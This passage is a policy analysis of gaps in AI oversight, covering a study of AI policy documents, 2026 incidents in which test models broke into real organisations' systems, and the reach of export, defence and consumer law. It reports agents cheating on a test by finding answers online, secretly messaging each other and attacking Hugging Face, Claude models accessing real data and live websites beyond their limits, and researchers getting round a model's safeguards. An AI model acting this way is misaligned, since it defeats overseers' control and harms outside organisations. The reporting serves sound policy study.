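Hung and colleagues took their 684 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The documents date from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 and include bills that never became law. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how fully each document covered 14 sectors and 24 risks. A brief mention scored two out of three, and a clear description of rules or safeguards scored three.

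Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a subject, and depth is the share of those mentions that cover it in detail. Finance and insurance appears in 93 documents, a breadth of about 14%, and 36 of the 93 cover it in detail, a depth of about 39%.

| Subject | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 282 |
| Public administration | 392 | 269 |
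| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Risks from AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |

The expert opinions come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, the experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a scale from one to five.

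The divergence score compares those ratings with how often documents that mention a risk also mention the sector. Experts gave finance a median rating of five for its vulnerability to fraud and scams. Subtracting one and dividing by four converts this to 1.0 on a scale from zero to one. Of the documents that mention fraud, 20% also mention finance, a coverage of 0.2, so the divergence is 1.0 minus 0.2, or 0.8.

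Hung and colleagues repeated this for all 24 risks and combined the results into a score for each sector, giving large gaps extra weight. A second version also takes depth into account, so a sector gets less credit if documents mention it only in passing.

Finance has the largest gap between rated vulnerability and breadth of coverage. Experts gave it the highest possible median rating for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mention it. Finance and health care have the largest gaps when the comparison also includes depth of coverage. Public administration has one of the smallest gaps in breadth, because more than half of the documents in every group mention it and experts rated it less vulnerable to most risks.

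Only nine documents mention the risk from AI agents interacting with one another, although experts considered several sectors highly vulnerable to it. Sixteen mention the danger that AI will devalue human work, but none covers it in detail.

The scores are best read as a ranking. Finance could score zero on fraud only if every federal document that mentions fraud also mentioned finance, which would be pointless. A document counts even if it mentions the two subjects in unrelated passages. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which presents the data behind the study, warns that the AI classifier tends to find coverage too readily when a text contains governance language, so real coverage may be lower than the counts. An appendix to the study swaps the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks and weapons, which is probably only an error in the table.

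### Did mandates cause the American gaps?

The study cannot show how common the pattern is across countries, because AGORA leaves out most laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Financial supervisors use many such laws. For example, a rule that makes a bank check its suppliers already covers an AI company that supplies the bank, so the supervisor may see no need to write a new document. Finance could therefore score badly because its regulators have strong existing powers or because they have neglected AI, and the score alone wouldn't show which. The study also misses the revised federal guidance on model risk, which came out three months after its cut-off.

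Another problem is that the study includes bills, and existing agency mandates do not limit what members of Congress can propose. A bill can change those mandates or create a new agency. If hundreds of bills ignored a risk, that would be better evidence of legislators' interests than of limits on regulators. The study also gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order.

The heavy coverage of public administration fits the idea that officials write rules for the organisations they can most easily command. The White House can tell federal agencies how to use AI without first finding authority over a private company. Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern abroad, where 46% of provisions on assessing large-scale risks put the duty on a public authority. But federal agencies are also testing AI in their own work, which would be a good reason to write rules for them regardless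 of any regulator's mandate.

Sorting the American documents by issuing agency and leaving out the bills would be a much better test of whether agencies with different statutes mention different risks.

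## Which frontier-model risks fall between agency mandates?

Identifying the dangers that nobody is responsible for requires checking, for each risk, whether any agency has an addressee, a protected interest, a trigger and a power that fit it. Counts of laws and guidance are not enough, because they only show where governments have placed duties. This section starts with a series of accidents in 2026, because officials had to work out whether any of their powers applied.

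### Test models that broke into real systems

AI companies test how well their models can hack so that they know which safeguards to add before release. The tested models lack some of the protections in customers' versions, so they should have no way to reach outside systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI models got past barriers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on the model were trying to cheat on a test by finding its answers online. OpenAI had set them to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages, then shared discoveries and divided up the work.

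The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

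Meta later reported a similar incident, according to Gold's CNN article on American AI oversight, *‘It feels like early COVID’*. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website when the practice version of the form failed to load. The State Department processed none of them, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

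### Did the companies have to tell anyone?

California came closest to having a reporting duty that applied. Its 2025 frontier-model law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A California State Senate summary lists loss of model control as an example. But under the definition quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

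Pho (2026) covered the hack for the San Francisco news site Mission Local in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office told legislators that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, even though the office was the right body to receive one and had an interest in public safety. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

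With a lower threshold, the public would probably not have learned of the incidents much sooner. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. Anthropic identified its three cases on 24 July and published them on 30 July. Both companies disclosed well within the 15 days.

The longer delays came before the companies understood what had happened. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The people handling a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. A duty to report near misses might have alerted an official to the May events in time, but only if somebody at OpenAI had recognised them as a near miss.

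Most other reporting duties fall on the victim. Under the GDPR, an organisation that suffers a personal data breach generally has 72 hours after learning of it to tell its data protection authority. If the private data taken from Hugging Face included Europeans' personal data, Hugging Face may have had to file a report, while OpenAI, whose models took the data, would normally have had no duty to do so. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had entered. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so their deadlines could not have started until Anthropic contacted them on 27 July.

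Criminal law was also hard to apply. Hacking offences in Britain and the United States generally require a person who knows the access is unauthorised, or intends it. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, and there is no sign that any employee wanted it to attack another company.

Gold describes the White House's cyber office, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the Pentagon all taking part in AI oversight without agreeing on who was ultimately responsible. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had about 30 staff and depended on voluntary agreements with developers.

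The White House's new AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Around the same time, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training. It is unclear what penalty a company would face for failing to disclose an incident.

On 4 September the chair of the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister to ask which reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair also asked whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough.

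California Attorney General Bonta took the strongest known action. His office subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and then sued the company in mid-November, about four months after the attack. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

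The suit relies on two general laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, meaning things that harm the community at large. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The company had assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A developer that had made no such promises would be harder to accuse of deception, even if its tests were just as dangerous.

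The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report says the company found out from an internal security alert on 19 July. An inspector with a right to see the company's logs could have settled this within days. In California, the question may have to wait for evidence from a lawsuit.

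### Seven risks and their nearest agencies

The test incidents involved hacking ability, weak control and models that no customer had used. The table applies the same four elements to these and other frontier-model risks.

| Risk | Nearest agency | Main missing element | Other law that partly applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Agencies that oversee work with dangerous pathogens and chemicals | Addressee and trigger: duties start when somebody handles the material | Weapons offences; export controls |
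| Offensive hacking ability | Cybersecurity agencies and financial supervisors | Addressee: duties fall on possible victims | Hacking offences; export controls |
| Loss of control | California's emergency office | Trigger: the July hack did not meet the reporting threshold | Consumer protection, nuisance and negligence |
| Use of unreleased models inside the developer | California's emergency office | Power: it receives risk assessments but cannot stop the use | Negligence; data protection law, if personal data are involved |
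| Release of weights | US Commerce Department | Power: nobody can recall the copies | Export controls, with a broad exception for published technology |
| Failures of many interacting agents | Financial supervisors, for markets | Addressee: each firm may have done nothing wrong | Contract and negligence |
| Harm visible only when incidents are added together | None clearly | Trigger: each incident is too small | Group lawsuits in some countries |

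### Help with weapons

Several countries control who may keep dangerous pathogens. In the United States, for example, a laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers a listed organism or toxin. This requirement does not cover an AI model that explains how to grow a listed organism, because the model does not possess the organism and its provider is not a laboratory. Similarly, Gold writes that there are established laws and protocols for scientists who test new viruses, but no equivalent standards for companies that test AI models.

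Criminal law covers people who try to make biological weapons. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop or acquire a biological agent without a peaceful justification, so police can act before an attack. But police need a suspect, and an AI provider that did not know what a user was planning would probably not be guilty of a crime.

The size of this risk is disputed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons, but that interest does not show how much a model would help them. Making a pathogen takes laboratory skill as well as information, and experts disagree about how much of that skill a model can replace. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, notes wider disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they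 are and how best to reduce them.

### Hacking ability

The evidence here is much stronger because models have now broken into real companies without anyone asking them to. Agencies have mostly responded by telling potential victims, such as banks, to fix their own systems faster. That response leaves out the developer and potential victims that no agency supervises closely, such as a small manufacturer or a school.

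Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to hack, and also to supply a tool while believing that somebody is likely to use it for hacking. A prosecutor might try to charge a developer with the second offence, but it would be hard to prove for a model that most customers use for ordinary programming.

American export law has gone further. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and its public version, Fable. According to Gold, officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the government's actions overblown, and both models later became widely available. The order shows that an agency can sometimes stop a frontier developer without an AI law. But export law mainly exists to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so it is a poor tool against a criminal in the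 US who uses an American model to attack a US hospital.

### Loss of control and use inside the company

Loss of control means a model acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop it. People disagree about how much to conclude from the incidents, because they were brief and the companies regained control.

In its July report, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It accepted, however, that one model had gone further to complete its task than it should have. Anthropic later signed an agreement giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world. In its complaint, California plays down talk of rogue AI and treats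 the attack as the foreseeable result of careless testing.

How an incident is described may decide which agency takes an interest. An open internet connection on a test machine looks like a computer security problem, which many agencies know how to handle, but none of them is responsible for a model that rationalizes continuing an attack. If officials record only the faulty connection, they could require better barriers without learning why three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

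Regulators have even less authority when a model never leaves the company. Medical device rules depend on what a seller claims about a product, and bank supervision applies only when a bank is involved. A data protection authority can ask about personal data in the training material, but a company can use a model to write code or design its successor without raising questions about personal data. According to the law firm O'Melveny, California requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not give the office power to order a developer to stop that use.

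Such documents are useful only if companies produce them. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The strongest worry about internal use is that AI could build more capable AI with little human involvement. In the letter that Burnham read to MPs, the AI Security Institute reported evidence that AI is already speeding up development. It called the eventual extent "highly uncertain", according to the transcript published by Byrne. Outsiders can't easily reduce that uncertainty while the relevant evidence is inside companies that do not have to share it.

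### Releases that nobody can undo

The manufacturer of a faulty medical device can usually trace and replace the units it sold. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot do this because people can copy the files to their own computers, train away the safeguards and pass the result on. A regulator might fine the developer or order it to take down the original files, but the copies would keep working.

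An agency would therefore need a power that applies before a developer publishes a model's weights. American export controls generally exempt technology that is already public, so a company may face fewer restrictions if it publishes its model than if it sells it to selected foreign customers. In Britain, developers do not need any agency's approval to publish weights.

Jurisdiction makes this harder. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers are releasing more of theirs with open weights. A British firm can download an open-weight model without signing a contract with the developer or becoming its customer.

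Experts disagree about whether the danger of open weights outweighs the benefits. Open weights let small firms run models cheaply and let researchers examine them without a company's permission. The balance also depends on what the model can do. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities behind the July attack. Developers could not withdraw the open-source ones the way OpenAI withdrew its research model.

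### When each part looks acceptable

Suppose several hospitals use AI agents to buy medicines. A rumour spreads that one drug is running short, and every agent sensibly orders early. Their combined orders empty the warehouses, and a clinic that still orders by telephone gets none. Each agent followed its instructions, and no hospital broke a rule. A health department might notice the shortage, but it would have trouble naming the firm that should have acted differently.

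Financial supervisors are better prepared for this kind of failure because their statutes protect the stability of a whole system. Few other agencies have a similar mandate. The evidence is also thin, and much of the work on herding in markets consists of simulations. In the OpenAI case, about 1,200 agents found the shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Those agents all ran on one company's computers, so it was obvious which company a regulator should address, but this would be much less obvious if the agents had belonged to fifty companies.

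Small incidents at different firms can also add up to a problem that no single report would reveal. According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared Californian and EU incident rules and found that neither had a mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Neither required companies to report near misses.

The 2026 tests show how such a pattern can go unnoticed. A company broken into through a weak password would not have seen the break-in as news about frontier AI. The break-in mattered because several developers had failed to contain their models within a few months. Anthropic looked for its own cases only after OpenAI had published, and a shared reporting system might have prompted that search earlier. The AI Security Institute later counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten test runs.

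Wider counts of AI incidents are rising too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Some of the increase may come from greater attention, because the database includes only incidents that people report.

### The ten gaps in British safeguards

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached its list of gaps after an inquiry that opened in October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that Britain lacks:

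1. definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds
2. statutory powers for access to models
3. independent checks of companies' safety claims
4. sufficient controls on training, containment and internal use before release
5. evidence of safety before release
6. mandatory incident reporting
7. powers to restrict or stop a model's deployment
8. sufficient safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed
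9. adequate liability and redress
10. sufficient protection for whistleblowers

One way to sort the list is to imagine merging all British regulators into one body with their existing powers and no new ones. If the merger would help address a risk, divided mandates are at least part of the problem.

A coordinating body would help with four of the gaps. Officials who now define harm differently would have to agree on common definitions, though Parliament would still have to decide how much risk of a disaster is acceptable. Reports about cyberattacks, data breaches and bank failures would arrive in one place, where somebody might notice connections between them. People harmed by AI would know where to complain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, which leaves some people without redress.

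Whistleblowers would benefit for a similar reason. British law makes it easier for workers to report concerns to a listed regulator if the matter is within its field. A bank employee worried about mis-selling can go to the FCA, but an engineer who thinks a laboratory's test barriers are too weak has no obvious regulator to report to.

The other six gaps would remain, because the merged body would have no general power over a model that is dangerous but breaks no existing law. It could demand proof before someone sold a diagnostic tool and stop a company from misusing personal data, but it could not require testing of a frontier model before release, check the developer's safety claims, set rules for the model's internal use or stop the developer from publishing the weights.

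Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical skill for some of this work, but the committee stresses that the institute is "not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to new models or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if it thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

Pending and proposed laws would address some of these risks. The government's October clause on inspecting AI companies could provide access to models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to assess the bill against its evidence on safety testing and incident reporting (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, though such powers would do little about a model that people had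 already downloaded. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

### Does all harm land in somebody's sector?

Defenders of the present system can reply that these are not really gaps, because harm always happens to somebody. The bank supervisor will act if an AI-assisted thief empties bank accounts, the health service will respond if a hospital's computers fail, and public health officials will handle an outbreak. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sector-based approach right in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

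Schwab and colleagues summarise a related argument by the writer Anton Leicht. He thinks countries without frontier developers have little chance of constraining American companies through domestic law, and points to the delays and political weakness of the EU's attempt. He argues that these countries should concentrate on how people deploy models.

The case for relying on existing supervisors is persuasive for many everyday faults, such as bad savings advice, where the supervisor understands the harm better than an AI specialist would. It is weaker for harm that arises before a model is released, spreads across many sectors or cannot be reversed.

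When the Hugging Face attack happened, the main model had no deployer or customers, so sector regulators had no firm to question, and the victim was the first outsider to discover the problem. Rules on misuse often apply just as late. In the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions address what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm".

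One advantage of waiting is that officials know what the harm is. A regulator that acts before a frontier model's release has to rely on forecasts, some of which could be wrong. That is a good reason to be careful about bans, but a much weaker reason to leave officials without access to tests or reports of near misses, which would help them find out which forecasts are right.

A different problem arises when one model's flaw reaches several sectors at once, because each agency might reasonably treat its share as a minor fault at a few firms. Even if all the agencies responded well, they would be correcting products one by one while the provider kept supplying the same model to everyone else.

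Sector regulators also tend to rely on remedies applied after harm occurs, such as fines, recalls and compensation. These work when a firm can stop the harm and repair most of the damage. They would do little about published model weights or a pathogen that has started to spread. Gomez and colleagues found that neither California nor the EU had a way to escalate an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible, so even the newer rules for frontier models do not provide for earlier action when harm would be permanent.

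## Can agencies stretch their existing powers to cover those risks?

Australia relies mainly on existing law to control AI. In December 2025 the Productivity Commission (2025), the government's independent economic adviser, supported this approach and recommended that ministers write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. Each regulator would first carry out a "gap analysis" of its own field, checking how firms use AI, whether this adds to the risk of serious harm, and whether current law already deals with that risk.

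The Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) argues that few AI risks are wholly new, so a regulator that knows an industry can usually recognise the harm. It discusses a European worry that AI could play inaudible sounds to keep lorry drivers at the wheel for too long. Australia already limits drivers' hours, so a haulage firm that kept drivers working past those limits would break the law whatever method it used.

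Existing law can also work sooner, because a regulator can publish guidance or bring a test case without waiting for parliament. A new AI act might duplicate older rules and still leave firms waiting for courts to interpret it. The commission warns that new rules can also be a burden, citing a study which found that the GDPR halved the number of new apps entering the market, but it concedes that most such evidence covers only the short term.

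Some early reviews support the commission. Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices found its own legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, although words such as "manufacturer" may need clearer definitions. The Treasury had similar doubts about that word in consumer law. Parliament can fix such wording fairly easily. In 2024 it also criminalised sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or deepfake.

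### Where the Australian method runs out

The deepfake offence, as the commission describes it, covers distribution, so it has much the same limit that stopped Ofcom from investigating images people made on the separate Grok app and kept to themselves. It also applies to the person who shares the image, not the company whose model produced it.

Gap analysis can also miss general-purpose models that are still in their developers' laboratories. The commission would give each review to the agency that knows a particular use of AI, and these models may not have a particular use yet. A device regulator can find a gap in device law without considering who is responsible for such models. Australia's new AI Safety Institute may help, since its job includes testing new systems and sharing what it learns with regulators.

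Many people who wrote to the commission wanted dedicated legislation because AI is developing so quickly. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decisions, argued that existing laws are "extremely difficult" to apply because AI systems and their supply chains are opaque, so regulators need an overarching act to make their older powers work. The Human Technology Institute suggested reviewing old laws and drafting new ones at the same time. The commission replied that nobody can design sensible AI rules before finding the gaps in existing laws.

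The 2024 paper accepts that regulating by use takes "patience". It adds that negligence or consumer law may be enough when a harm is reversible and money can compensate for it. Publishing a model's weights, however, cannot be reversed.

The commission cites car design standards as a justified technology-specific rule. Australia requires each vehicle model to meet these standards before anyone can import it, because the government decided that general rules could not adequately deal with design defects. The same reasoning could apply to a frontier model, since a bank or clinic that deploys it cannot correct its training, just as a driver cannot redesign a car's brakes. But most AI training happens overseas, where Australian law does not apply. American agencies have a better chance of dealing with the developers directly.

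### What could American agencies do without Congress?

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper from the research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), surveys the powers that federal agencies might use to track and license frontier models. Its short answer to whether those powers could support a complete system is "no". It deliberately includes some far-fetched ideas, for example that a 1934 communications law might let a president shut down data centres in an emergency. The pathogen programme is among the less promising options.

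The three leading candidates were the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

| Power | What it could require of a developer | Main limit | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Agencies have mostly used it to survey industries and speed up production | Reporting began by January 2024; President Trump revoked the underlying order a year later |
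| Export controls | A licence before foreigners receive a model | Published software is generally exempt, and online use may not be an "export" | Commerce rescinded a rule on model weights in 2025, then restricted two models in June 2026 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Safety conditions on foreign sales | It needs a declared emergency with foreign origins, and exempts "informational materials" | Commerce proposed customer checks for cloud companies in January 2024 |

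Emergency economic powers suit foreign threats better than domestic ones. The 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report deals that could let them train a dangerous model, but it would not have covered an American company training the same model in the United States.

Agencies can also attach safety conditions to federal contracts, and LawAI thought courts would probably accept this. A developer could avoid the conditions by giving up those contracts.

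### A wartime production law

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president collect information for national defence "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had mainly used this power for one-off surveys of industries, and last surveyed AI in 1994. President Biden's 2023 order used it to require ongoing reports from companies developing the largest models, covering their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of tests in which people tried to provoke dangerous behaviour.

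Critics objected that the act concerns production, not restriction. LawAI found that argument weak but agreed that indefinite peacetime reporting was unusual. Nobody had sued by the time LawAI published the survey, and the reporting duty ended early when the order was revoked. While in force, the duty applied to developers before a product existed, which most sector regulators' powers cannot do. It gave officials information but no clear power to stop a release.

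LawAI also considered stronger uses. The act protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, so competing developers could agree to limit the pace of their largest training runs. Another part lets the president allocate scarce materials, so officials could in theory reserve chips for developers that meet safety conditions. However, no administration had used that power since the Cold War.

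The next attempt to use the act on a frontier developer had the opposite aim. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality depended on exactly what the Pentagon demanded. Within days, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and designated the company a supply-chain risk instead. In three years, the government had used the same act both to gather safety information and to threaten a developer's own restrictions. The act is meant to protect national defence, and officials disagree about whether safeguards help or hinder that.

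### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the list of technologies that need an export licence, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A year later, the department wanted to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but had no listed category for them, so it sent an "is informed" letter. This is a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to China.

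The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented.

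Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the main legal difficulty. Under the export rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable online sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and had said that technology is not released just because someone could access it.

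Commerce could reply that a rival might copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The rules don't support that reply very well, because they exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

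Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal framework at least plausible. Answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. The model's weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect foreign staff. He noted that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members doubted the law already covered it.

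A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

### What the export order achieved

The order came quickly, three days after Anthropic released the models, once officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quicker reports of serious misuse. The agency had no AI statute, yet it obtained the filter and these commitments in 18 days.

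The order's effect on safety is less clear. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, reported that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same flaws. The new filter blocks harmless programming requests more often. The order also interrupted access to Mythos for the trusted organisations using it to defend their systems, and some of these organisations waited two weeks to get it back.

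Nationality is also a poor measure of danger. Under the order, an American engineer at Anthropic could keep using the models, but a Canadian colleague on a work visa needed a licence. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* describes the order as a possible safety intervention "carried out through the wrong instrument", and says it focused on foreigners because of the only law immediately available. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, similarly points out that a law that deals with separate shipments had to govern a service people use continuously.

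Commerce published no standard for how serious a weakness must be before it withdraws a model. The head of its export bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). This helped Commerce act quickly, but other developers could not tell whether they would be next.

### How voluntary is a voluntary review?

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that seemed to rule out licensing. It states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing new models. The order sets up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

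HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary such a review can be after the government has shown that it will use export controls. White House officials had put similar pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit its most advanced model to partners they had approved. OpenAI called that approach unsustainable, as Gold reports, and later released the model widely. A developer that expects another letter if it refuses a voluntary review may well cooperate.

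The review covers only part of the risk. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at explaining how to grow a pathogen might not qualify. The choice of agencies probably encouraged the focus on hacking, but alarm over Mythos would be enough to explain it.

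### Why aviation is an easier case

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has found it easier to apply its existing powers to AI than most agencies are likely to. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that keeps the AGORA archive, studied AI in aircraft systems and air traffic control while Biden's order was still in force. It concluded that the FAA's powers generally let it govern both the development and use of these systems.

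Aviation law gives the FAA the kinds of authority that agencies lack for many frontier-model risks. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots already answer to the FAA, whose central concern is safety. A manufacturer needs FAA approval before an aircraft carries passengers, and the agency can ground an aircraft it considers unsafe. The FAA also runs air traffic control, so it can decide what software its controllers use.

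CSET still found gaps in software assurance, testing, staff training, pilot licensing, cybersecurity and data management. Software assurance is probably the hardest to update. Engineers traditionally show that a flight program is safe by tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out, but nobody can trace a requirement that way through the billions of numbers in a neural network. The FAA can demand evidence of safety, but it doesn't yet know what evidence would be good enough.

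CSET expected agencies across government to be short of people who understand AI and to lack agreed tests. Biden's order was supposed to help with both problems. These are problems of capacity, so a larger budget and better research could do much to solve them without a new statute.

CSET recommends relying on existing agencies in other sectors too, at least in the near term, because they can respond quickly and know their fields. Aviation is a favourable test of that advice because the industry had used automation for decades and researchers had already studied what goes wrong when pilots depend on it. The FAA loses that advantage outside its field. It could keep an unreliable language model out of a cockpit, but it could not stop the developer from releasing a model that helps criminals attack an airline's booking system.

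### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries, so it does not need to show that an AI developer also works in a particular field such as aviation or telecommunications. LawAI thought the FTC might use this power case by case to make developers follow good safety practices, as it had done with data security. Some past FTC settlements had required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data. But LawAI saw little sign that the agency wanted a wider safety role, and commentators thought consumer law was an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.

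In 2026 the agency instead applied its consumer protection mandate to state AI laws. President Trump had ordered it in December 2025 to address laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement based on the idea that companies lead people to expect objective and accurate answers. A company that secretly distorts its model's answers for ideological reasons may therefore be deceiving its customers. The agency argues that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to force companies to do this, and that federal law overrides such a law "to the extent it conflicts".

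Unlike the FCC's theory under section 253, this argument does not depend on stretching the definition of a telecom service. Its weak point is the claim that federal law conflicts with Colorado's. Deception depends on what customers do not know, so a company could obey both laws by following Colorado's and telling customers how it had adjusted the model. In that case, federal law may not override Colorado's.

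"Truthful" is also an odd word for many systems that discrimination laws cover. A program that scores job applicants makes a prediction, and it may underrate good candidates from one group because its training data included few of them. Correcting this would make the scores more accurate. A policy statement cannot bind a court, and *Loper Bright* weakened the agency's position further.

Both of the agency's commissioners voted to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. It is unclear whether they have since adopted a final version. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law (Pillsbury, 2026), so a court may address that law first.

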